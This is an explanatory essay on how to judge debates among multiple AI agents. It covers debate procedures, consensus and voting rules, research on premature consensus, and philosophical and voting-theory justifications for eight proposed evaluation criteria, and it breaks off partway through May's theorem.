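# Criteria for judging collective reasoning in debates among AI agents

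## Debates among AI agents and why agreement is a poor test of them

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. Each agent consists of a model, its instructions and whatever it retains of the discussion. Researchers use these debates to get better answers to problems in mathematics, medicine or law, and to simulate how planners or politicians might argue over a policy. In both cases, someone has to decide how far to trust the result. Agreement among the agents is a poor test because they can easily agree for bad reasons. People usually rely on it because it is easy to detect and does not require knowing the right answer.

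### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate procedure that much later work follows. Du, Li and colleagues tested it mainly on three copies of ChatGPT. In the first round, each agent answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and instructs the agent to treat them as additional information and give an updated answer. The experimenter can repeat this step any number of times.

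In one of their transcripts, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one agent made algebra mistakes, tried out values for the rubies and settled on 225, while the other calculated 595. In the second round, the mistaken agent adopted the correct number of rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. In the third, it accepted 595. The debate worked in that a correct calculation replaced a wrong one. But the agent's last message only endorsed the other's figures and did not mention the emerald error, so even in this showcase example a reader cannot tell whether the agent saw its mistake or simply deferred.

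In experiments by Du and colleagues, debate raised accuracy on sums with six numbers from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, though *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) later attributed most such gains to voting alone. The debates typically converged, but on answers that were "not necessarily correct", which the agents would confidently affirm. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, an early hint that quick agreement is not good in itself.

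The pattern of communication in a debate determines whose answers each agent reads. Choi and colleagues write one agent's step as y(i,t) = D(x; R(i,t)), meaning that the answer of agent i in round t depends on the question x and on R, the previous round's answers from the agents visible to it. When everyone sees everyone, R contains all the answers. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares that arrangement with a chain, where each agent reads only its immediate neighbours, and a binary tree, where each agent exchanges messages with the one above it and up to two below. In a chain of four, a fact known only to the first agent needs three rounds to reach the last, compared with one when everyone sees everyone, and it arrives only if both agents in between repeat it.

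Designers can also put one agent at the centre to collect the answers and write the group's update. Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a small Qwen model over two rounds of debate. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 0.74 when every agent saw all the others' answers and 0.66 with a central agent. Most of the drop came from the two sets of mathematics problems. The central agent did slightly better on medical questions, so the result does not show that centralised debate is worse in general.

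### How a debate ends

After the last round the agents may still disagree, so the designer needs a rule for reducing their answers to one. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three rules in common use: a majority vote, a consensus requirement, and a further agent that decides (here called a moderator). He reserves "consensus" for cases where nobody disagrees with a proposed solution or, better, where everyone explicitly accepts it. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, use the word more loosely, counting agreement among more than half, more than 66% and all of the agents as three grades of consensus. Readers can therefore tell little from the word alone about how much agreement a study required.

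The rules can also be combined. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) run up to five rounds of debate and stop early if the agents agree. If the agents never agree, a moderator chooses a final answer from the debate's history.

Kaesberg and colleagues changed the decision rule and held everything else fixed, using small Llama 3 models for the main comparison. On average, consensus rules did better on tests of knowledge, by 2.8%, and voting did better on tests of reasoning, by 13.2%. Voting was far ahead on murder mysteries and reading comprehension but level with consensus on the remaining reasoning test. Debates under a consensus rule took 1.42 rounds on average, so many stopped almost as soon as the agents had read each other's answers. Debates with voting took 3.38 rounds, but agents could not vote until the third turn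 was over. Under approval voting, where an agent may back as many answers as it likes, 59% of debates ended without a decision, largely because agents voted for everything.

The harm from requiring consensus seems to depend on model size. *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of debate structures in legal reasoning, reports that models with about 8 billion parameters did clearly better with voting, because forced consensus often led them to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was flawed. Models with at least 30 billion parameters generally did better with consensus.

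"Debate" is also the name of a different procedure, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. In it, agents argue before a human judge. Their arguments are meant to inform the judge, and the debate succeeds if a judge who could not have settled the question alone reaches the right verdict. The debaters need not agree, and there would be little point in asking them to. Theorists have proved guarantees for formal versions of this method, but these assume optimal play and a specified kind of judge. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the reasoning behind AI systems' claims auditable, notes that the guarantees do not carry over to ordinary discussion among language models.

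### Questions with and without an answer key

Arithmetic problems and multiple-choice exams have an answer key, so an evaluator can mark the group's answer against it. For these tasks, agreement matters mainly as a signal to stop the debate, or when the system is in use and nobody has the key.

Contested questions of policy or value have no answer key. Pitre and colleagues set up agents as stakeholders in Miami's city planning, conditioned on interviews with people from public agencies, private industry, academia and non-governmental organisations. Each agent rates its agreement with statements on a five-point scale, such as that cities should ban development in coastal zones even at a cost to economic growth. An evaluator who wants a number is tempted to measure agreement, but agreement deserves least trust on such questions because lasting disagreement may be the accurate result. For this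 reason, some of the material Wan and colleagues chose included moral dilemmas, taken from a Reddit forum, on which human annotators had failed to agree.

### Three agents, one wrong answer

An example adapted from Pitre and colleagues shows how a test of agreement goes wrong. Three agents work on a sum whose answer is 40. In the first round they answer 20, 40 and 50. Agent 1 sounds very sure of its 20, and in the second round the other two switch to 20, saying they did so because Agent 1 gave that answer. A second group starts with the same three answers, but Agent 2 goes through Agent 1's argument and explains why it still believes the answer is 40. Agent 3 finds the explanation convincing and moves from 50 to 40. Agent 1 replies to it but keeps its answer of 20.

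| | Round one | Round two | Consensus test | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20, 40, 50 | 20, 20, 20 | Pass | 20 (wrong) |
| Second group | 20, 40, 50 | 20, 40, 40 | Fail | 40 (right) |

The consensus test gives a higher score to the group that abandoned a correct answer for no reason. A designer who then pushes agents harder towards consensus will get more debates in which agents do this.

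Several measures of debate quality track how fast a group's answers draw together, and for this they use entropy, a number for how widely a set of answers is spread. If p is the share of agents that give a particular answer, then entropy is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the different answers. With logarithms to base 2, the first group gives:

Round one: H = −3 × (1/3) × log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.58  
Round two: H = −1 × log₂(1) = 0

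The second group's entropy falls from 1.58 to about 0.92 and stays there as long as the two camps remain. Entropy is zero when the agents are unanimous and highest when every possible answer has equal support. It does not depend on which answer won, so three agents on 40 would also score zero. It also ignores the distance between answers, so a group split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" has the same entropy as one split evenly between the two ends of the scale. Pitre and colleagues therefore use the standard deviation for graded opinions and keep entropy for multiple-choice answers.

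An example with three invented agents can't show how often this happens. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by an overlapping team (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence from a larger collection of debates. Out of 7,300 attempts at tasks such as medical, financial and coding questions, the team collected 3,211 debates that ran for more than one round and ended in a wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that ended in a right one. Premature consensus, meaning agreement before the group had dealt with the available evidence and objections, appeared in 71% of the failed debates, but also in 20% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%. Errors in forming a consensus became more frequent in round two, when agents first saw each other's answers, which also fits the example. These are correlations, and language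 models assigned the labels, though the labels matched human annotation fairly well.

### Copies of one model

Agreement would still be a poor test even if no agent ever deferred to another. Most experiments use homogeneous groups, in which every agent runs on the same model. The copies give different first answers because a language model generates its words partly at random, and designers often add variety by telling the copies to act as different people, such as a doctor, a professor and a mathematician. But the copies share the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes.

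Agreement among agents is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose three agents each get yes-or-no questions right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.343 and all three wrong with probability 0.027, so unanimity favours the right answer by nearly 13 to 1. If they always err together, the odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or a little over 2 to 1, the same as for a single agent. Real copies fall somewhere in between. *TRACE* treats convergence as close to uninformative unless something else, such as outside adjudication, supports it. On this view, an added agent helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the others. The paper states explicitly that applying this to debates among language models is a modelling assumption, not a theorem.

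Groups built from several different models ought to be more independent than groups built from one. In a small trial by Du and colleagues, with only 20 school mathematics problems, Google's Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT solved 14, while the two solved 17 when they debated. In the collection of failed debates, Pitre and colleagues found that same-model teams had fewer breakdowns in communication than mixed teams but more failures to recover from a mistake. They suggest that same-model teams coordinate easily because they share blind spots. Even in mixed groups, errors can become linked once agents have read each other's answers, so only the first round offers anything like separate opinions.

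### What there is to judge

If agreement is a poor test, an evaluator has to specify what a criterion should measure. The three candidates are the answer, the exchange that produced it, and the information that survived the exchange. Outcome measures assess whether the answer is correct, whether the agents share it, or whether they are satisfied with it, so a consensus test is an outcome measure. Process measures score the exchange by how positions and arguments changed from round to round. To measure what information survived, Wan and colleagues give each agent some of the facts about an issue at the start and then check how many of those facts still appear in the agents' messages after each round.

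The outcome of a debate, the quality of the exchange and the survival of facts can vary independently. In the treasure-chest debate, the answer was right but the exchange was ambiguous. In the first group of the 20-40-50 example, all three went wrong. The lost information was the most serious problem, because the final messages left out whatever working had led Agent 2 to 40, and a moderator who read only those messages could not have recovered it. Of the eight criteria that Pitre and colleagues propose, six concern the exchange, two concern the outcome, and none directly concerns the survival of facts.

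Judging an exchange or a set of facts requires reading a lot of text, so researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or label what it reads. Pitre and colleagues give their judge the question, the debate so far and one new message, and have it score from 0 to 1 how well the message justifies its answer in light of the discussion. The context is necessary because a message can sound convincing alone and still ignore an objection raised a round earlier. LLM judges' scores are known to shift with the wording of the instructions and with surface features of the text, and a single overall score for a debate hides what went well or badly in it.

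Model judges are least dependable where the task calls for judgment. When Wan and colleagues had a model mark which facts were critical to an issue, human annotators agreed with about 77% of its labels, but their agreement with one another was only moderate, at 0.54. Part of the error comes from the question rather than the model, so a better judge would not remove it.

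## The philosophical case for each criterion

The eight criteria that Pitre and colleagues propose come from political philosophy, economics and the study of group decisions. Most derive from deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions gain their authority from public argument among free and equal citizens, not from votes alone. Pitre and colleagues call the criteria axioms but prove nothing from them. They present the criteria as a minimal set of constraints that recur in the literature, and defend each in a sentence or two with references to earlier works. The case for each criterion therefore depends on the arguments in those works and on whether those arguments apply to debates among language models.

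| Criterion | What it requires | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity (belief-change sense) | Agents meaningfully revise their positions during the debate | Agents only restate fixed views |
| Responsiveness | Other agents' arguments cause those revisions | Agents change their minds independently or by coincidence |
| Openness | Agents engage with counterarguments, and good ones can move them | Dogmatism and strategic entrenchment |
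| Non-domination | No single agent controls the discussion or its result | One agent dictates the answer |
| Pluralism | Real differences of view survive long enough for agents to examine them | Imitation and a rapid collapse into one view |
| Conditional convergence | Agreement counts in a debate's favour only if reasoned exchange produced it | Agreement through coercion, fatigue or conformity |
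| Stability | No agent would do better by changing only its own final position | Agreement that rests on pressure or strategic compliance |
| Agent utility | The result does not systematically disadvantage some of the participants | Agreement at a subgroup's expense |

### Truth and entitlement

People want discussions to meet criteria like these for two reasons. The first is that a group that meets them may be more likely to reach the truth, and the second is that its members may be entitled to such treatment whether or not it improves the answer. For example, a town might let every resident speak before it votes on a new road. This rule may bring out facts that the planners missed, but most residents would want it even if it never did. The first reason applies to AI agents if groups of them behave like human groups in the relevant respects, but the second applies only if the agents can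 have entitlements.

In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) lists four things that anyone who argues in earnest takes for granted: the discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, participants mean what they say, and no coercion affects whether they say yes or no. If these conditions hold, only "the unforced force of the better argument" decides the matter. Habermas insists that these are duties of argument and not moral duties, so someone who breaks them has stopped arguing properly but has not thereby wronged anyone. Moral obligations enter later, when people use such arguments to decide which norms should bind them all.

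Other writers have found truth and entitlement harder to separate. The philosopher of science Helen Longino holds that a community's knowledge is objective to the extent that its members can criticise one another effectively, which requires diverse investigators. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, replies that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement among people about context-dependent standards. Freedman thinks this still gives a good reason for wanting diversity, but a political one. If she is right, that reason does not obviously apply to a group of AI agents.

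### Revising a position

Monotonicity in the belief-change sense, which is unrelated to monotonicity in voting theory, rests on the idea that people deliberate to learn. Habermas (2022), in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, writes that deliberation lets participants improve their beliefs, and that without mutual criticism they could not learn from each other. If everyone leaves with exactly the opinions they brought, the discussion may not have served its purpose.

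But this argument supports less than the criterion demands. Habermas's conditions govern the reasons for which a participant says yes or no, and someone who hears a weak objection and rejects it has fully met them. Longino is more explicit. Rolin (2021) lists her four norms for a scientific community as publicly recognised venues for criticism, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority. Uptake is the closest of these to monotonicity, but Lee and Schunn describe it as covering new data, reasons and arguments as well as changes in belief. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino writes that individuals need not recant under criticism, though the community's beliefs must respond to discussion over time, and that a scientist who defends her work well improves everyone's understanding of it.

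Requiring every agent to revise its answer in every debate would penalise Agent 2 for rightly keeping its answer in the second group of the 20-40-50 example. It makes more sense to require that each agent revise at least sometimes over many debates. An agent that starts out wrong a third of the time and has never changed its answer in a hundred debates is not learning from anyone, even if each refusal looked reasonable at the time.

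Responsiveness also requires that the debate cause the agents' changes of mind. Agents can change their minds independently, for instance because each thought about the question again, and in that case the debate had no effect. Pitre and colleagues cite *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), in which the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defend a principle they call reciprocity. The principle holds that citizens who will live under a common decision owe one another reasons that anyone seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. Their argument is mainly about respect, since a law coerces people and they are due a justification they could share.

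However, reciprocity governs what reasons speakers must offer, while responsiveness concerns what moves listeners. An agent may give reasons that everyone could accept and still persuade nobody. Another may switch because three peers outnumber it, even though none of them gave it a reason. Pitre and colleagues intend to exclude that switch, because they want revisions to be caused by other agents' arguments and not merely by their answers. A point about truth and cost therefore supports their criterion better than Gutmann and Thompson do. If an agent would have made the same revision alone, the designer could have asked it to reconsider and saved the expense of a debate.

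Openness requires agents to engage with counterarguments. Pitre and colleagues support this criterion by citing the American philosopher John Dewey, among others. In his 1939 address *Creative Democracy*, Dewey described democracy as a way of life in which people treat those who disagree with them, even profoundly, as people from whom they may learn. Openness in this sense is a disposition, and an agent can have it without ever changing its mind. An agent that answers every objection well and keeps its view meets the openness requirement but fails monotonicity. It also looks much like a dogmatic agent that replies politely. Telling them apart requires giving each a good argument and seeing how it responds, and a single transcript may not contain such an argument.

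Philosophers dispute how far an agent should revise its view when an equally competent peer disagrees. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic and work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident, since each has as much reason to suspect their own sum as the other's. Thomas Kelly had argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that someone who has in fact reasoned correctly from the evidence need not give way merely because a peer disagrees.

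Their dispute affects how an evaluator should treat conformity, which means adopting an answer because peers hold it. On Christensen's view, a bare answer from a reliable and independent peer is some evidence, so an agent can reasonably become less sure after seeing it, but shouldn't move further than the evidence warrants. Copies of one model are less independent than Christensen's two friends with a bill, so their agreement or disagreement should count for less. On Kelly's view, Agent 2 was entitled to keep its answer of 40 if its working was sound. Both views allow an agent to keep its answer with good reason, since Christensen's friends can check the sum again, and the one whose answer holds up can then be confident in it. An openness criterion should therefore assess whether an agent dealt with the objection, and treat a change in its answer or confidence as only one possible sign that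 it did.

### Influence and domination

Non-domination takes its name from *Republicanism* (1997) by the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when the interfering party can do it at will, without being forced to consider the other's interests. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could at any moment, so the slave has to stay in favour and watch what he says. Pettit concludes that the slave is still unfree.

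A transcript can't show power that an agent has but doesn't use. Suppose one agent writes the summary that all the others read, as in the centralised debates described earlier. It could drop any contribution it disliked, but if it agrees with the others it has no reason to, and the transcript will look equal. To find domination in Pettit's sense, an evaluator has to check who the design allows to edit messages, end the discussion or choose the answer. It would also help to rerun the debate with the powerful agent holding a different opinion and see whether the others can still resist it. Pitre and colleagues measure influence only among the debating agents, so they leave out the moderator, the one participant with the power to impose a result.

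The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In the second group of the example, Agent 2 had all the influence, but only because its explanation convinced Agent 3. Pettit does not count persuading someone with reasons they are free to reject as interference. The criterion Pitre and colleagues propose is really about the concentration of influence, and it owes more to their other source, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worries that confident or high-status speakers stop others from contributing what they know.

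If the worry is about truth, though, equal influence is often the wrong target. Imagine a yes-or-no question on which one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with independent errors. If all three have equal weight and the majority decides, the group is right with probability

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792.

If the other two follow the expert, the figure is 0.9. Equal influence lowers it by almost eleven percentage points in this case. Longino allows for differences in expertise with the word "tempered". As Lee and Schunn explain, her norm adjusts intellectual authority to capacity, education and other opportunities. Habermas asks for an equal opportunity to contribute, which still allows contributions to have very unequal effects on the outcome.

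Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that "asymmetric influence can be desirable" when one agent may simply know the answer, and they restrict their criterion to groups without a hierarchy in which each agent should have an equal say. For questions with an answer key, they therefore gave the agents complementary roles, such as sceptic, evidence reader and verifier, so that each would have something distinct to add. The restriction is reasonable, but it excludes many systems in use. Designers also don't always know which agent is the expert, and an agent that merely sounds sure can be mistaken for one. Equal influence then gives some protection against deferring to the wrong agent, though requiring that every agent be heard and answered would protect against the same mistake with fewer drawbacks.

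### Keeping disagreement alive

Pluralism has the longest philosophical history of the eight criteria. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that to silence an opinion is to assume one's own infallibility. The opinion may be true. More often it contains part of the truth, which the prevailing view lacks and can gain only by being challenged. Even if the opinion is wholly false, people who never have to answer it will hold the true one as a prejudice, with little understanding of the reasons for it. Mill therefore defends pluralism mostly as a means to truth and understanding.

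Mill also thought that people need to hear objections from those who believe them and will argue for them as hard as they can, not just from their own teachers, who choose how to present them. A common way to add variety to a debate among agents is to instruct one of them to disagree. Mill would have doubted that this is enough, but that doubt assumes that belief improves an argument, and a language model may argue as well for a position it was told to take as for any other.

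Sunstein's *Why Societies Need Dissent* (2003) describes how disagreement can vanish even when everyone is reasonable. People speak in turn, each with some private evidence. The first two say A. The third has evidence for B but sees two opinions against one, and says A. The fourth hears three opinions for A and follows, without knowing that the third had evidence for B. Sunstein calls this a cascade. Following the crowd is often sensible for the individual, but it withholds information the group needs. A dissenter supplies that information and often suffers for it. The argument supports collecting first answers before anyone speaks, as most multi-agent debates do, and keeping those answers visible afterwards.

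In *Democratic Reason* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that democracy tends to make good decisions because including more people brings more ways of seeing a problem. She relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), which shows that under certain conditions a randomly chosen group of diverse problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones. One condition is that everyone is trying to maximise the same thing. Landemore accordingly defends cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people interpret a problem and search for solutions, which she distinguishes from diversity of goals.

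Her argument best suits the criterion for medical questions, where Pitre and colleagues use it least, because agents with different approaches to such a question share a goal. The stakeholders in Miami's city planning disagree partly over what to aim at, such as how much growth to give up for safety from floods, and a theorem about shared goals doesn't cover that disagreement. Mill's argument about partial truths still applies in Miami. So does an argument from entitlement, because each suppressed view there belongs to a group the decision would affect.

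Pluralism also has limits that its defenders acknowledge. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, tests Longino's theory against the case of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president whose public doubts about the cause of AIDS drew attention to a few scientists who denied the role of HIV. Mainstream scientists objected because the view could have disastrous consequences for treatment. A community that has already examined a dissenting view may do harm by continuing to treat it as a contender. Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as knowledge advanced. He thought this was necessary, though he regretted losing dispute as a stimulus to thought.

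### When agreement counts

Conditional convergence is the criterion for when disagreement may end. Pitre and colleagues draw on the psychologist Irving Janis, who popularized the idea of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). In his account, groupthink occurs when a close-knit group's desire for unanimity overrides its motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically. His best-known case is the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Several of President Kennedy's advisers had doubts but kept them to themselves and took the others' silence for consent. Janis recommended that leaders withhold their own opinions at first, that members take turns as devil's advocate, and that a group meet again after reaching a preliminary consensus to air any remaining doubts.

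Janis worked from histories of a few decisions whose outcomes he already knew, so his book illustrates a mechanism but can't show how often it operates. It does show why agreement needs a condition, since the advisers would have passed any consensus test.

Pluralism and conditional convergence are in tension. A group satisfies pluralism completely if nobody ever yields, and it loses some of the variety that pluralism protects when its members agree. Pitre and colleagues reconcile the two by putting disagreement first and allowing agreement to follow if it emerges gradually. But gradualness is a poor measure of whether the agents have examined the arguments. If one agent points out that another has added 35 instead of subtracting it, everyone should agree at once, and a slower debate would be no better. On a question of value, the agents might properly still disagree after ten rounds of patient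 exchange. Janis's extra meeting comes closer to what the criterion requires, because its purpose is to find out whether anyone still has an objection, however long the discussion took.

It is also unclear how much the agents must agree on. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen imagines three Belgian regions that all vote for a common currency. One votes for it to lower transaction costs, another to improve inflation performance and the third to lower interest rates, and each rejects the other two reasons. All three support the currency, but a majority rejects each reason for it. Some political philosophers accept agreement of this kind, since each party has a sufficient reason of its own, and even John Rawls did not require everyone to have the same reasons. Moen argues for a procedure in which the group must also find reasons it can give collectively, because members then have an incentive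 to share what they know. Agents that agree for incompatible reasons would satisfy a weak reading of conditional convergence, but they would have no common explanation to give a user who asks why the group chose its answer.

### Whether consensus is the goal

A more basic objection is that deliberation does not aim at consensus, so a criterion should not reward it. Scholars have raised this objection mainly against the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024 to help people find common ground on political questions. The AI mediates between human participants. Each person privately writes an opinion, one language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how much each participant would endorse them. The participants rank the drafts, criticise the winner and rank a revised set. The designers named the system after Habermas because, on their reading, he proposed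 that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that they treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so assumed before anyone took part that democracy aims at consensus.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine misread Habermas. In his account, Habermas holds that the right kind of discussion requires openness to agreement but does not have to end in agreement. Someone who has no interest in agreeing, and only wants to impose a position, is manoeuvring rather than arguing. But people who are open to agreement may still find that they cannot agree, and the machine does not allow for that result. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, attributes much the same argument to Alessandro Volpe. Volpe, in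 *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, grants that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity.

The late Habermas agrees with them. He writes that "to argue is to contradict" and that people who care about the truth of their convictions intensify political disputes. He holds that public deliberation should be judged by the quality of contributions, and he calls a consensus there "in any case unattainable". He presupposes agreement only on the constitutional principles under which citizens conduct their disputes.

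A fair reply also comes from Habermas, who describes argument as a cooperative competition whose participants are united from the outset by the goal of agreement. His principle is that everyone concerned could accept a valid norm in such a discussion. Agreement is thus more than a precondition in his theory, since participants aim at it and it is part of what makes a norm valid. Still, it does not follow that actual agreement is a good measure of an actual debate. A real group may run out of time before agreeing on a norm that everyone could accept under ideal conditions, or it may unanimously accept one that would not survive further argument.

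The other reply is that a group must agree before it can act, as the machine's designers claim. A city does have to decide whether to allow building on the coast, but it can decide by majority after a good discussion and leave the losing side free to reopen the question. Gutmann and Thompson expected reasonable people to keep disagreeing about some moral questions, such as abortion. They asked citizens who disagree in this way to keep justifying themselves to one another and to favour policies that reject as little as possible of what their opponents believe.

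The objection does not defeat conditional convergence if evaluators apply the criterion as worded. It is a standard for judging agreement when agreement occurs, so a debate that ends in well-argued disagreement does not violate it. In practice, however, the instructions given to agents tend to reintroduce consensus as a goal. Pitre and colleagues tell their agents to work towards a shared answer or stance, which encourages the agreement that evaluators are meant to treat with caution under this criterion.

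### Stability and the participants' satisfaction

The remaining two criteria concern the end of the debate. Stability is based on John Nash's idea of an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Nash proved in a short 1950 paper that a broad class of games has at least one. Pitre and colleagues reason that if an agent would still prefer a different final position, given the others' final positions, it may have agreed because of pressure or strategy.

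Nash's proof doesn't show that equilibria are good. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who both confess are in equilibrium, although each would be better off if both had stayed silent. Stability also doesn't reliably detect conformity. If agents value agreement with their peers, three agents who have all copied the answer 20 are in equilibrium, because any one that changed its answer would disagree with the other two. The criterion works as intended only if an agent's utility reflects what it believes independently of its peers, but Pitre and colleagues define utility by peer support for multiple-choice questions.

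They also link stability to incentive compatibility, a separate property that a procedure has when participants do best by reporting their real views. A debate that rewards agreement can reach a stable outcome and still give every agent a reason to hide its doubts.

The agent utility criterion guards against agreement at the expense of some participants. Pitre and colleagues cite the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. Sen points out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that an arrangement can be efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, and still be appalling for those at the bottom. An average can likewise hide one agent's loss behind large gains for the other two. Pitre and colleagues use an average for their main score but also examine how the changes are distributed.

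Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine, whose designers chose statements by maximising the group's expected endorsement, takes people's preferences as given, when deliberation should be a place to reflect on what those preferences ought to be. This objection matters for any comparison of satisfaction before and after a debate. Suppose an agent for private industry comes to accept a ban on coastal building and reports that it is content. It has lost nothing by its new preferences but a great deal by its old ones, and a third party can't tell from the report whether a good argument changed its mind or the other agents wore it down. Satisfaction is evidence of fair treatment only if the exchange was sound, so this criterion depends on the six that concern the exchange.

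### When the participants are AI agents

The arguments from truth are hypotheses when applied to AI agents, and some depend on human psychology. Janis explained groupthink by the comforts of belonging to a close-knit group, but a language model has no such relationships to protect. The agreeableness that Du and colleagues noticed may come from training instead, so it may need a different remedy. Sunstein's account of cascades applies more readily, because it requires only that agents give weight to earlier answers and don't show the evidence behind their own. Landemore's argument requires agents that approach problems differently, which copies of one model may not do.

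The arguments from entitlement mostly don't apply when the agents speak only for themselves. Pettit objected to domination because of what it does to a person who must live at another's mercy. A program that answers a sum and is then switched off has no obvious claim against being dominated, and Pitre and colleagues do not assert one. They call for equal influence because the agents in their chosen setting represent different perspectives. For a group of agents working on mathematics problems, then, non-domination and agent utility have to be justified by better answers, and if an unequal group gives better answers, these criteria give no reason to object to the inequality.

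When agents represent people, those people may be owed consideration that the agents themselves are not. If the objection raised by the agent for non-governmental organisations goes unanswered, so does the organisations' concern. Equal influence then works like a rule of fair representation, and one agent's greater knowledge becomes a weaker reason to let it prevail.

Several of the criteria are also harder to apply when an agent stands in for a real person. In their political debates, Pitre and colleagues had agents play senators such as Bernie Sanders and Tim Scott, and told them to answer consistently with the persona while considering the others' arguments. Such an agent can't meet Habermas's condition that participants mean what they say. The instruction to stay in character also limits how far arguments can change its position. A simulated senator that gave up a lifelong position after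 two rounds would score well on monotonicity but would be a poor likeness of the senator. One that held firm might look dogmatic when it was only portraying the senator accurately. The evaluator has to decide whether the debate is meant to find a good policy or to predict what these people would say, because the same behaviour counts in an agent's favour for one purpose and against it for the other.

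Critics of the Habermas Machine doubt that good conduct among stand-ins could give people what they are owed. Palomo Hernández observes that its human participants intervene only four times, twice to write an opinion and twice to rank statements, always in private and without arguing with one another. In his view, this makes them objects of the process more than its agents. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the wider hope that AI will repair democratic procedures. When AI agents simulate the stakeholders in a debate, the real stakeholders don't get even those four chances to take part.

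Zaghouani proposes that systems that mediate among people let participants flag any clause that misrepresents them. Each participant would get at least three challenges per round, with more for people from under-represented groups, and nothing would stand until humans, who could also veto it, had ratified it. He presents this as an untested blueprint and expressly does not propose that language models deliberate on their own, but his requirement is still a useful check on those that do. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss cases where an agent misrepresents its persona. Their Miami agents could meet all eight criteria even if the public agencies agent argued for something that the officials interviewed for it would reject, and only those officials could point this out.

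## What voting theory proves about monotonicity and consistency

Pitre and colleagues call their criteria axioms, following social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual opinions into a collective decision. Its theorists state conditions precisely enough to prove which voting rules satisfy them and which combinations of conditions no rule can satisfy. Their results apply to the last step of a multi-agent debate, when a program reduces the agents' final answers to one. The results do not carry over directly to the eight criteria, partly because "monotonicity" has several meanings.

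### Three meanings of monotonicity

In voting theory, a rule is monotone if extra support never makes a winning option lose. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) and *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2023) both use the word in this sense. Pitre and colleagues mention the voting axiom in their survey of earlier work, but their own criterion requires agents to change their beliefs during a debate. "Monotone" could also describe a debate whose accuracy never falls as the group adds rounds. Debates may not have this property. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments in *The Cost of Consensus*, debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single model working alone.

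A debate can use a monotone voting rule and still not be monotone in the share of agents with the right answer. In the first group of the 20-40-50 example, two agents revised their answers before a monotone majority vote, and the share with the right answer fell from a third to zero.

Some common voting rules violate monotonicity. Suppose 17 agents rank three options. A program eliminates the option with the fewest first-place rankings, then counts each agent's vote for whichever of the remaining two it ranked higher.

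| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 5 | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |

The program eliminates C, whose supporters prefer A to B, so A beats B by 11 to 6. Now suppose the two agents in the last row move A to the top of their ranking. This change makes A lose, because B now has only four first places and is eliminated instead of C. B's four supporters prefer C to A, so C wins by 9 to 8.

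### Majority voting on a yes-or-no question

With only two options, there is a strong argument for simple majority voting. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that always returns a result (yes, no or a tie) and also satisfies three conditions:

- Anonymity: if agents exchange votes with one another, the result stays the same.
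- Neutrality: if every agent reverses its vote, the result reverses too.
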